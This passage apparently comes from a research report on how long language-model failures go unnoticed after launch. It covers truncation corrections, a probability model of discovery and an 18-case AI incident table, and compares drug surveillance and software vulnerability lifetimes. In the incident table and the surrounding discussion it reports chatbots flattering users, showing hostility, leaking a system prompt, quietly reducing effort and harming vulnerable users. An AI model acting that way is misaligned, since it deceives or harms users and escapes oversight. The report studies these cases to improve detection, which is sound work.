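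f(t) ÷ F(c)

where f(t) is the probability of a delay of t days and F(c) is the probability of a delay of at most c days. If a fault launched ten days before the cut-off and came to light after four, its short delay is weak evidence that delays are short in general, because the list could not have included it with a delay of more than ten.

Correcting for missing cases can work well when the longest delays are short compared with the observation period. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) estimated the time from catching COVID-19 to first symptoms from 65 early cases. The mean was 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after, close to the 4.84 days they obtained from a later set of 162 cases. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

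The same correction fails badly on the hundred failures if the researcher assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of delays. If the researcher assumes a single exponential distribution, the corrected mean is about 57 days, hardly different from the uncorrected 56. The fitted curve also implies that only about 0.17% of failures are still undiscovered, when the true share is 24%.

Knowing the right shape for the distribution of delays would not be enough to estimate the mean precisely. Suppose the researcher could also tell which 26 of the known failures were the hard ones. Their delays average 160 days. If discovery took practically forever, the observed delays would be spread evenly over the year and average 182.5 days. With 26 cases, chance alone typically moves the average by about 20 days, so the data would be compatible with a true mean of about six months or anything longer.

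### Delays longer than the observation period

Truncated data alone cannot show how many failures have delays longer than the observation period, however much of it there is. Suppose another hundred failures had launched on the same day and nobody could find any of them for ten years. The true share of failures discovered within a year would fall from 76% to 38%, but the list after a year would contain the same 76 cases with the same dates. In the formula, F(365) and f(t) for every delay within the year would both be half as large, so the ratio would not change.

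*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) shows that, without further information, the share of delays that fall within the observation period could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Running the Kaplan-Meier calculation backwards in time avoids assuming a particular shape for the delay distribution, but it estimates only how delays are distributed among those short enough to observe.

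A researcher can estimate the missing cases by assuming a shape for the distribution of delays, but this means extending the curve past the data. Seaman and colleagues show how unstable such estimates can be, using 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and only 2% had survived for more than 30 days. After correction for the missing deaths, estimates of that share among everyone who would eventually die ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the assumed shape and the fitting method. Curves that nearly coincided within the observed period differed widely beyond it, so a good fit to the known cases doesn't show that the rest of the curve is accurate.

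Seaman and colleagues accept that a lack of long delays among the oldest cases can suggest that long delays are rare, but they warn that delays may fall into two groups, one much longer than the other. Language-model failures likely follow this pattern, since some are conspicuous and others silent.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists use nowcasting to estimate how many events have happened but are not yet in the records. If only a fifth of past cases were reported to health authorities within a week, 40 reports from the latest week suggest about 200 cases. The method assumes that reporting is as fast now as it was before, and that researchers have waited long enough to see the slowest reports from earlier periods.

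Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to AI incidents. For deepfakes, they found that 97.7% of incidents since 2021 entered the record within four months, and they raised the counts for the last four months accordingly, by up to five times for the most recent. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking late reports for a real decline. But the 97.7% covers only incidents reported by September 2025. It leaves out any incident from 2023 that is first reported in 2027, for example, so the true share is lower by an unknown amount.

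A researcher estimating how many faults remain undiscovered would also need delays measured from launch rather than from the first harm. Preferably, these would come from launches old enough for nearly all their faults to have been found.

### Uncertain dates, famous cases and recent launches

Many faults have no exact start date. It is better to record the earliest and latest possible dates, and allow for both in the analysis, than to keep only the well-dated cases. Charniga and colleagues advise against excluding infections with uncertain dates, because those with certain dates may differ from the rest, as they surely do for chatbot faults. ChatGPT's leak of memorised text, for example, began between the service's launch and the day researchers first noticed it, so its delay was between 140 and 363 days. *Estimation of delay to diagnosis and incidence in HIV* treats unknown infection dates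 similarly, limiting each to a plausible period and using patients' blood measurements to narrow it.

Relying on famous cases causes a different problem, because the corrections above assume that every discovered failure is equally likely to be listed. Suppose that in the invented example all 50 easy failures make the news but only one in five of the known hard ones does. The list then contains about 55 cases, and its mean delay falls from 56 days to 17. The bias can also raise the mean, as when a scandal becomes famous because it lasted so long. Public attention may also affect how many incidents are recorded. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes, months had nearly twice as many recorded incidents for each standard deviation increase in search interest, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

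Failures from recent launches appear in the data only if they were discovered quickly. In the table above, the mean delay is 122 days for launches two years ago and 2.7 days for launches 30 days ago. The underlying failures are identical, but comparing the two means makes discovery look 45 times as fast for the recent launches. An overall average is biased further downward when launches are becoming more frequent, because more of the list is then recent. Charniga and colleagues cite simulations of a fast-growing epidemic in which ignoring truncation cut the estimated mean delay by up to half.

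Reports of deepfake incidents from before 2019 often came several years late, while the median delay since 2021 is one day. Part of this drop could be because recent incidents have had less time to be reported late. An incident from 2018 had the full five years that the study allowed for a late report, but one from January 2024 had only 20 months. It would be fairer to compare the share of launches, or of harms, that became public within a fixed time such as 30 days, leaving out any that are not yet 30 days old.

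### A protocol for building a case list

The following procedure would avoid most of these biases. It takes longer than searching for known failures, because the researcher has to wait.

1. Fix the definitions before collecting anything: which kinds of failure count, what counts as a launch, and what makes a report a public discovery.
2. List launches without regard to whether anything went wrong. Release notes and published system prompts can supply many of them, and regular automated checks of a model's output can catch some unannounced updates. If there are too many to follow, choose a random sample.
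3. Search for failures of every launch on the same schedule, for example after 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, using the same forums, issue trackers, news archives and incident databases each time. Searching harder after a scandal would bring back the bias towards famous cases.
4. Record the earliest and latest possible dates for the start of each fault and for its public discovery. Keep cases with uncertain dates, and record ignored first reports separately.
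5. Keep launches with no known failure. For each one, note when observation ended and why, and in particular whether the developer withdrew the model.
6. Test a random sample of the launches that seem free of faults. This is the only step that provides evidence about failures nobody has reported. If 60 such launches all pass, the share with the fault is probably below 5%, provided that the test would have detected it.
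7. Report the Kaplan-Meier curve, the number of launches still under observation at each point, and the mean up to a stated limit. Publish the data, including the launches where nothing happened.

A researcher who has only a list of known failures can still add the launch date and cut-off date for every case, fit several types of curve, and publish corrected and uncorrected estimates together, as Charniga and colleagues recommend. The researcher should also state which failures the result covers, for example "among failures discovered within a year of launch, half were discovered within three days".

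## A probability model of discovery, and the features that predict speed

The public found some of these failures within hours and others only after a year or more. A simple probability model helps explain the difference. It splits discovery into steps and multiplies their probabilities.

### The discovery rate

Suppose people use a chatbot N times a day, and each use has a chance f of producing a particular failure. The person who sees the failure recognises it with probability r. Someone who has recognised it reports it where others take it up with probability s. The discovery rate, or expected number of public discoveries per day, is then

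λ = N × f × r × s

If the rate stays constant, the expected delay is 1 ÷ λ days.

For example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million uses a day and fails once per million uses, or 100 times a day. If half of the people affected recognise the failure, and one in a hundred of those reports it successfully, the rate of successful reports is 100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 a day, and the mean delay before the first one is 2 days. If only one person in 1,000 recognises the failure, the rate falls to 0.001 a day and the mean delay rises to 1,000 days. The chatbot would then need 50 billion uses a day to bring the mean delay back to 2 days.

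Individual delays vary widely around the mean, following the same exponential curve as in the example of a hundred failures. When the mean delay is 2 days, the public finds half of the failures within 1.4 days, but 5% go undiscovered for more than 6 days. When the mean is 1,000 days, half go undiscovered for more than 693 days and 5% for more than eight years.

### Realistic values

Failure rates are often high enough to produce many examples a day. Williams and colleagues found invented facts in about 268 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2, and disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. At 100 million answers a day, the lower rate would produce 4,600 failures.

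Recognition can be much rarer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did worse with the first chatbot but rated both about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The students had an advantage over ordinary users, who seldom have a better chatbot for comparison.

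*WaLLM* (2025) studied a chatbot on WhatsApp and judged about 9% of its answers unacceptable. After nearly two-thirds of those answers, users didn't correct the chatbot, rephrase the question or ask for a new answer. Some may have noticed the error and not bothered to respond, so this is only a rough guide to how often users notice errors.

Users rarely report anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those clicks include praise and reach only the developer, so users are probably even less likely to report an ordinary mistake publicly, though they may be far more likely to report a shocking one.

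People are also less likely to report a failure they enjoy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the user discussions it examined, while some users valued the same behaviour as emotional support.

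### Where the assumptions break

The formula assumes that uses are independent, but failures often cluster. Claude's routing bug repeatedly affected the same users, and when a hundred failures all reach one person, only that person can notice them. Recognition can also depend on who is affected. If a chatbot mostly misleads beginners, the average user's ability to spot mistakes is a poor guide to the chance that anyone will spot these.

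The discovery rate can also jump after a public post. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague and saw that Twitter's preview had cropped the colleague out. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) report in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that he swapped the two faces and got the same result, and that thousands of others joined in with tests of their own. One user placed Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, then exchanged their ties to check whether a red tie affected the crop. Once a post prompts this kind of search, the old rate no longer applies, because people are no longer finding the failure only by chance.

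People may not believe a first report until others support it. If the public accepts a failure only after five independent reports, the mean delay is five times as long, or 10 days in the first example. How quickly support arrives depends on whether others can repeat the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Two faults can each affect one use in a million but have very different elicitation probabilities. If every request has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a sceptic who copies the reported request will almost certainly get a good answer. But if the fault comes from one unusual request that fails every time, the sceptic can confirm the report at once.

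Developers also have their own ways of finding faults, such as automatic alarms. If these work independently of users, their discovery rate adds to the users' rate. Alarms add nothing for a silent failure, which doesn't trigger them. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe software that dropped parts of conversations while every standard check passed. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were running a separate test of whether chatbots stay consistent over many turns.

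Putting average values into the formula can give the wrong delay for a mixture of failures. If one failure has a mean delay of 2 days and another has 1,000 days, their average delay is 501 days. Their average discovery rate is about 0.25 a day, and inverting that rate would wrongly give a delay of about 4 days.

### Failures that no single output reveals

The formula does not work for statistical failures, which appear only when someone compares many outputs from before and after the change.

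ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" illustrates how many responses an analyst needs to detect such a change. OpenAI reported that the word became 2.75 times as frequent but did not say how common it had been. This example assumes that it rose from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2.75 in 10,000, and that an analyst counts it in n responses from each version.

1. The expected counts are 0.0001n and 0.000275n, so the expected difference is 0.000175n.
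2. Counts of rare events have a variance about equal to their mean. The variance of the difference is therefore about 0.000375n, and its standard deviation is √(0.000375n).
3. If nothing had changed, the difference would exceed 1.96 standard deviations in either direction only 5% of the time. The analyst uses this as the threshold for an alarm.
4. For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, the expected difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it, at 2.80.
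5. Setting 0.000175n = 2.80 × √(0.000375n) gives n = 2.80² × 0.000375 ÷ 0.000175², or about 96,000.

The analyst would expect roughly 10 responses that mention goblins from the old version and 26 from the new one. If the word had been ten times as common to begin with, about 9,600 responses from each version would be enough.

This assumes the analyst already suspects the word "goblin". Someone checking 1,000 words at once needs a stricter threshold to avoid dozens of false alarms. Dividing the 5% false-alarm risk among the words raises the required sample to about 294,000 responses per version. OpenAI avoided needing the larger sample because a researcher had suggested the word.

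The average Cider Chat user had 97 turns in nine weeks and at that rate would need about 170 years to reach 96,000. A developer with 100 million responses a day collects that many in 83 seconds, so almost all of the developer's delay is the time before somebody thinks to count.

Outsiders could sometimes do this count themselves if both versions were still available through the API. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of three models, which is slightly more than the number needed here. But the API's answers would be generated without ChatGPT's system prompt or its optional personalities, and the goblins were concentrated in one of those personalities.

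Detecting only that a model has changed is much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks by their method at 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. However, the method needs word probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

### Failures that nobody has thought of

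Testers can estimate f for a failure they have defined. If they see none in n trials, f is probably below 3/n, by the rule of three. For failures nobody has imagined, they can estimate only the combined chance of meeting any new type.

The classic tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 test sessions each show a failure type that appears in no other session, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 5%. A general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) limits the error, with 95% confidence, to at most 16 percentage points for 1,000 sessions and 1.6 points for 100,000. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a system has encountered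 too rarely for its answers to be reliable.

A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing when it looks low enough is likely to stop too soon, after a run of sessions that happened to show few new types of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit on the chance of a new type that stays valid however often the developer checks. They applied it to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. In simulated testing on these sessions, the chance of a new type in the next session began at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%.

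Testers can forecast further when they know what behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of a small set of requests was to elicit the behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied a related method to 7,725 harmful requests, using 30% of them to estimate how dangerous the worst of the rest would be.

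All this work estimates how often failures happen and doesn't measure how soon people notice them. If the certified chance of a new kind of failure were one in a million per use, a service with 100 million daily uses could still produce 100 such failures a day. The estimates also leave out any type of failure that graders always mistake for success. Li and colleagues allow for unreliable automatic graders, but only if every real failure has some chance of being checked correctly. They also acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful.

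### Eighteen cases compared

The table scores earlier cases on eight features that might affect the discovery rate. Y means yes, P partly, N no and ? unknown. "In one output" means a single output contained the evidence, even if only an expert could recognise it. "Provoked" means people were trying to make the system misbehave before the discovery. "Known date" means users could tell when the faulty version launched. The table omits incidents during developers' private tests.

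| Failure | Discovery delay | In one output | No expertise needed | Public setting | Shocking or funny | Provoked | Heavy use at launch | Known date | Victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shows strangers' chat titles | Up to 9 hours | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | P |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | Hours | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y |
| Tay's racist tweets | Under 16 hours | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
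| Grok praises Hitler | Under 16 hours, by xAI's account | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | P | Y |
| Bing Chat reveals its system prompt | 1–2 days | P | P | N | Y | Y | P | Y | N |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Within 2 days | Y | Y | N | Y | P | Y | N | P |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Perhaps 4 days | N | N | N | N | N | Y | Y | P |
| Bing Chat's hostility, February 2023 | 5 days | Y | Y | N | Y | P | P | Y | Y |
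| Errors in Bing's demonstration | Up to 7 days | Y | N | Y | P | N | P | Y | N |
| Gemini's images | 8 days | P | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | Y |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 24 days | N | N | N | N | N | Y | N | P |
| Sydney's hostility in India | At least 81 days | Y | Y | N | Y | N | ? | N | Y |
| ChatGPT's goblins | About 4 months | N | P | N | Y | N | Y | Y | P |
| New York's illegal advice | 5 months | Y | N | N | P | N | N | Y | N |
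| ChatGPT's memorised text | 140–363 days | Y | N | N | N | P | Y | ? | N |
| GPT-4o's answers to Adam Raine | About 15 months | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| Air Canada's wrong advice | At least 15 months | Y | N | N | N | N | N | N | Y |
| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer | Up to 25 months | P | Y | N | Y | N | ? | Y | N |

Ten of the 18 failures became public within eight days, and the other eight took between 24 days and about two years. All four failures in public settings were among the faster ten. Seven of the faster ten needed no expertise to recognise, compared with three of the slower eight. People were at least partly trying to provoke five of the faster ten, but only one of the slower eight. The faster failures were more often shocking or funny (eight of ten, against four of eight), and their victims more often knew that something was wrong (five of ten, against two of eight).

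Three features hardly separate the groups. Evidence in a single output was almost as common among the slow cases as among the fast ones, because a business owner may read plainly illegal advice and believe it. A known date of change also made little difference. It makes a fault easier to trace and reverse, but people can notice that a chatbot is praising Hitler without knowing when it changed. Heavy use was common in both groups, but the table is a poor test of how much audience size matters because most of these systems had very large audiences.

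No single feature was enough for fast discovery. Almost anyone would have recognised the danger in Raine's conversations, but nobody who might have reported it was reading them. Moffatt knew that Air Canada's chatbot had been wrong, but few others had reason to care about one refund. The goblins were funny, but each looked like a harmless joke. A model that multiplies probabilities would predict this, because one very small factor makes the delay long. The public finds a failure fast when someone who sees it knows it is wrong, wants to tell others, and has an audience that will listen or can repeat the test.

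*When Errors Become Narratives* found a similar pattern in a single system, where how long a fault stayed hidden depended on its distance from any person or monitor, not on how complicated the code was.

### How far to trust the pattern

Eighteen cases are too few to establish which features predict how quickly a failure is discovered. If a public setting made no difference, all four public cases would still be among the ten fastest about 7% of the time. With eight features to compare, one such result is not surprising. The four cases are also not independent, since three happened on the same social network and two of those involved Grok.

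The cases are also famous, and how they became known affects the pattern. Most of the public failures come from news reports and the deaths come from court cases, so the table partly reflects its sources. A conspicuous failure that drew no attention for two years might never have become known, which would make conspicuous failures seem to be discovered faster than they are.

Finally, anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and a failure is easy to call shocking after millions of people have shared it. It would be fairer to have people score newly found faults from a plain description, without knowing how long each had lasted, and then compare their scores with the delays.

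### Why many users are not enough

The first known complaint about the error in Gemini's images came eight days after launch, and the pause came after three weeks, even though Google had a large audience from the start and noticing the error took no expertise. The case is an exception to the popular rule of thumb that faults are found quickly in a system with many users.

Two factors in the model could explain the delay. Many people may have dismissed one unexpected face as chance, which would lower r, and the early forum complaints reached few people, which lowers s. The dates are not enough to determine which mattered more. The underlying rate is also very uncertain, because a single delay of eight days is compatible with a mean delay of anywhere from 2 to 316 days.

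In India, two users recognised the problem with Sydney and complained publicly, but nobody took up their reports for almost three months. More users would have produced more complaints, but each would have had little chance of spreading from a forum that no reporter was reading. When similar behaviour appeared in a product that journalists were watching, it became public in five days.

Two discussions of Twitter's cropping tool allow a closer comparison, because they involved the same platform and algorithm. In January 2019, twenty months before the test with the two politicians, a user pointed out that the tool had cropped the heads off two women in a group picture but left the men's. Only a handful of people joined in, although this user had about as many followers as the one who started the later discussion. Shen and colleagues suggest that the later case drew more people because it was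 easier to imitate and came when many were already discussing racial justice, but they leave the question open.

They also compare two review sites. Customers of Booking.com found that a hotel could not score below 2.5 out of 10, even if they gave it the lowest mark for everything. The fault was real, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1, but customers had no way to talk to one another on the site and the discovery attracted little publicity. Business owners on Yelp, who had a forum and whose income was at stake, accused the company of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to almost 700 lawsuits and wide press coverage, but the suits failed and nobody proved the bias.

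## Drugs and software: how long defects stay hidden there

Researchers have studied hidden defects in medicines and software for decades, and they typically report that defects took several years to discover, far longer than the hours it took people to notice Grok praising Hitler. But the drug figures mainly describe harms that were hard to find, because trials catch most of the obvious ones before a drug goes on sale.

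### Why drug trials miss rare harms

Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. The rule of three, a simple calculation, estimates how common a side effect can be and still not appear in a trial of a given size.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a share p of the people who take it. The chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a trial sees no cases, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

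(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If no cases appear among 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. With no cases among 1,000 patients, it could be as high as about 1 in 333. If a million people later take a drug that harms 1 in 1,000, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

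The rule applies to harms that almost never occur without the drug. If a harm also occurs in untreated people, researchers have to show that it became more common with the drug, which takes far more patients. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, and the drug doubles that to 2 in 1,000. The formula used for ChatGPT's goblins gives 2.80² × 0.003 ÷ 0.001², or about 23,500 patients in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A six-month trial of any size will also miss a harm that begins after a year.

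### Looking for harms after approval

Post-market surveillance began with spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm tells the regulator or the manufacturer. This method works best when the illness is unusual and follows soon after the dose. Many suspected reactions go unreported. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, list some of the reasons: health workers forget, lack time, don't know how to use the system, have conflicts of interest or are unsure that the drug was to blame.

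Reports alone do not show how common a reaction is, because they do not record how many people took the drug without trouble. AI incident databases have the same weakness. Drug regulators partly get around it by comparing a drug's reports with those for other drugs. Suppose 25 of a new drug's 500 reports (5%) concern liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports for all other drugs. The new drug's share is five times as high, which is a good reason to investigate. It is not proof that the drug causes liver failure, because a news story linking the two could by itself prompt more such reports.

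Regulators can also search health records for harm that nobody has reported. Insurers and hospitals know who received a drug and who later fell ill, so researchers can calculate actual rates of illness. They compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not, or compare each patient's health just after a dose with their health at other times. Comparing users with non-users is difficult because people who take a drug are often sicker to begin with.

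### Four years to the first new warning

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and public safety alerts. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines (32%) had at least one such event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 2.5 to 6.0 years.

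Downing and colleagues followed medicines from approval, including those that had no safety problems, so they could estimate that about 31% of new medicines have a safety event within ten years. Nobody has a comparable figure for language models. The 4.2-year figure covers only the 71 medicines that had a safety event. It measures the time until the FDA acted, and someone may have published a warning sign well before that.

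Safety events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs, 2.2 times for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on preliminary evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times for drugs it approved close to its own deadline. Haste might explain the last two increases, but events were less than half as frequent when the whole review took under 200 days, perhaps because the FDA finishes the most straightforward applications quickly.

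Delays from other studies are hard to compare because the researchers counted different events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-six of them (69%) had a safety action, after a median of only 2.2 years. But most of the actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, and only six drugs received a new boxed warning. There had also been little time for late harms from the newest drugs to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

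### Withdrawn medicines

Onakpoya and colleagues looked only at the worst cases, medicines withdrawn because of suspected adverse reactions. They found 462 by searching regulators' records, reference books and medical journals, then looked for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal.

| Median interval (middle half of cases in brackets) | All 462 medicines | Those launched after 1960 |
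|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first row is the closest to the discovery delay measured for chatbots. The second shows how long a drug can stay on the market after someone publishes a warning. Even then, withdrawal was often partial, with 179 of the medicines withdrawn in a single country and only 43 worldwide.

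Onakpoya and colleagues found that the first report appeared sooner for more recently launched drugs, and they credit this largely to better surveillance. They may be right, but truncation would produce the same pattern, because a drug launched in 2005 could enter their list only if a country withdrew it by 2013.

In 71% of cases, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was a description of individual patients, such as a case report. That share fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though there were only 26 of those. For most of the period, then, discovery depended on a doctor suspecting the drug and writing about it.

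### RotaShield and Vioxx

Two well-known products show why some defects are found quickly and others slowly. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. This was weak evidence that the vaccine caused the condition, because even if it had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. But the label mentioned the condition, and health officials knew to watch for it.

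By early July 1999, the US reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. With about 1.5 million doses given, roughly that many cases would be expected by chance in the week after vaccination. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first. Early results from health records also suggested that the vaccine increased the risk. On 16 July, 319 days after the vaccine was licensed, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending its use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. A later study found that infants were more than 20 times as likely as usual to develop the condition between three and 14 days after the first dose, although the risk was still only around 1 in 10,000.

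The heart risk of the painkiller Vioxx took much longer to establish. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, and in November 2000 its maker, Merck, published a trial of about 8,000 patients with arthritis. Heart attacks were several times as common among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right or Vioxx was causing heart attacks. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a three-year placebo-controlled trial in people with a history of bowel polyps. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo.

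The condition RotaShield caused is rare among infants and appeared soon after the dose, so a few cases were enough to raise suspicion. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one after a year on Vioxx had no particular reason to blame the drug. Even thousands of such cases would look ordinary without a comparison group. Officials were also already watching for RotaShield's harm, whereas Merck had an innocent explanation for the warning about Vioxx.

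How long the Vioxx delay lasted depends on which date counts as public discovery. The first clear evidence became public 18 months after launch, but people argued over what it meant for almost four more years.

A chatbot that worsens some users' mental health is more like Vioxx than RotaShield, because mental health problems are common anyway and may take months to develop.

### Security flaws in software

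Software engineers can often date a defect more exactly than doctors can, because programmers record every change to the code. The best-studied defects are vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 known vulnerabilities from 11 large open-source projects. They measured the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The date of introduction is usually unknown, so they estimated it from the age of the lines that the fix changed or was next to. For 1,171 flaws with known origins, the estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

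| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google's browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (a browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

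Older and smaller studies gave similar averages. *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) describes a 2010 analysis that found an average of about five years for the Linux kernel. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-sharing site GitHub, puts the time before detection at about four years, though it warns that its method probably overstates the delay.

An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, so over that range old flaws were about as hard to find as new ones. Within a given project, lifetimes did not differ significantly between types of flaw. The arrival of fuzzers, programs that test software with huge amounts of unusual input, did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of the memory errors they are good at finding. These results cover only flaws that were found and fixed, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

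The time to a repair can differ from the time to public discovery, because someone may find a flaw and keep it secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, analysed a private research group's data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The vulnerabilities dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability stay secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group finds the vulnerability. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5.

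RAND's average is longer than the four years from the code histories, even though RAND counted from private discovery rather than from the earlier date when the flaw entered the code. A likely reason is that RAND used Kaplan-Meier and related methods to include flaws that were still secret, whereas the code histories contain only flaws already fixed. BUSBY may also have kept flaws that were unusually hard to find.

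RAND also found that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stockpile in a year. That is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years, which at a constant rate of discovery would mean losing about 13% a year. The 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, which may account for some of the gap. In a conference presentation of the research, Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections. Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, disagreed with the results and told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. However, an estimate from experience could easily be too low if it draws mainly on flaws that have already been discovered.

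### Heartbleed and Shellshock

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, which millions of websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer was supposed to send the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message, so someone who sent one word and claimed it was thousands of characters long got back the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

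The faulty version of OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw 754 days later, on 7 April 2014. That is a long time for such a dangerous flaw, but it is less than a third of the average for OpenSSL flaws. Two teams had found it independently, a short time apart.

Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, stayed hidden for about 25 years, from 1989 until it became public on 24 September 2014. Bash, a program that runs commands on many computers, could receive small pieces of code through text settings, and the flaw made it also run any commands placed after that code. This did little harm at first because outsiders had few ways to change those settings. The code hardly changed, but web servers later began copying text from visitors into the settings, which let strangers run commands on the server.

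Neither flaw disturbed ordinary users. Heartbleed leaked data only when someone sent a message that misstated its own length, which normal browsers never did, so more ordinary traffic to the affected websites would not have led to earlier discovery.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

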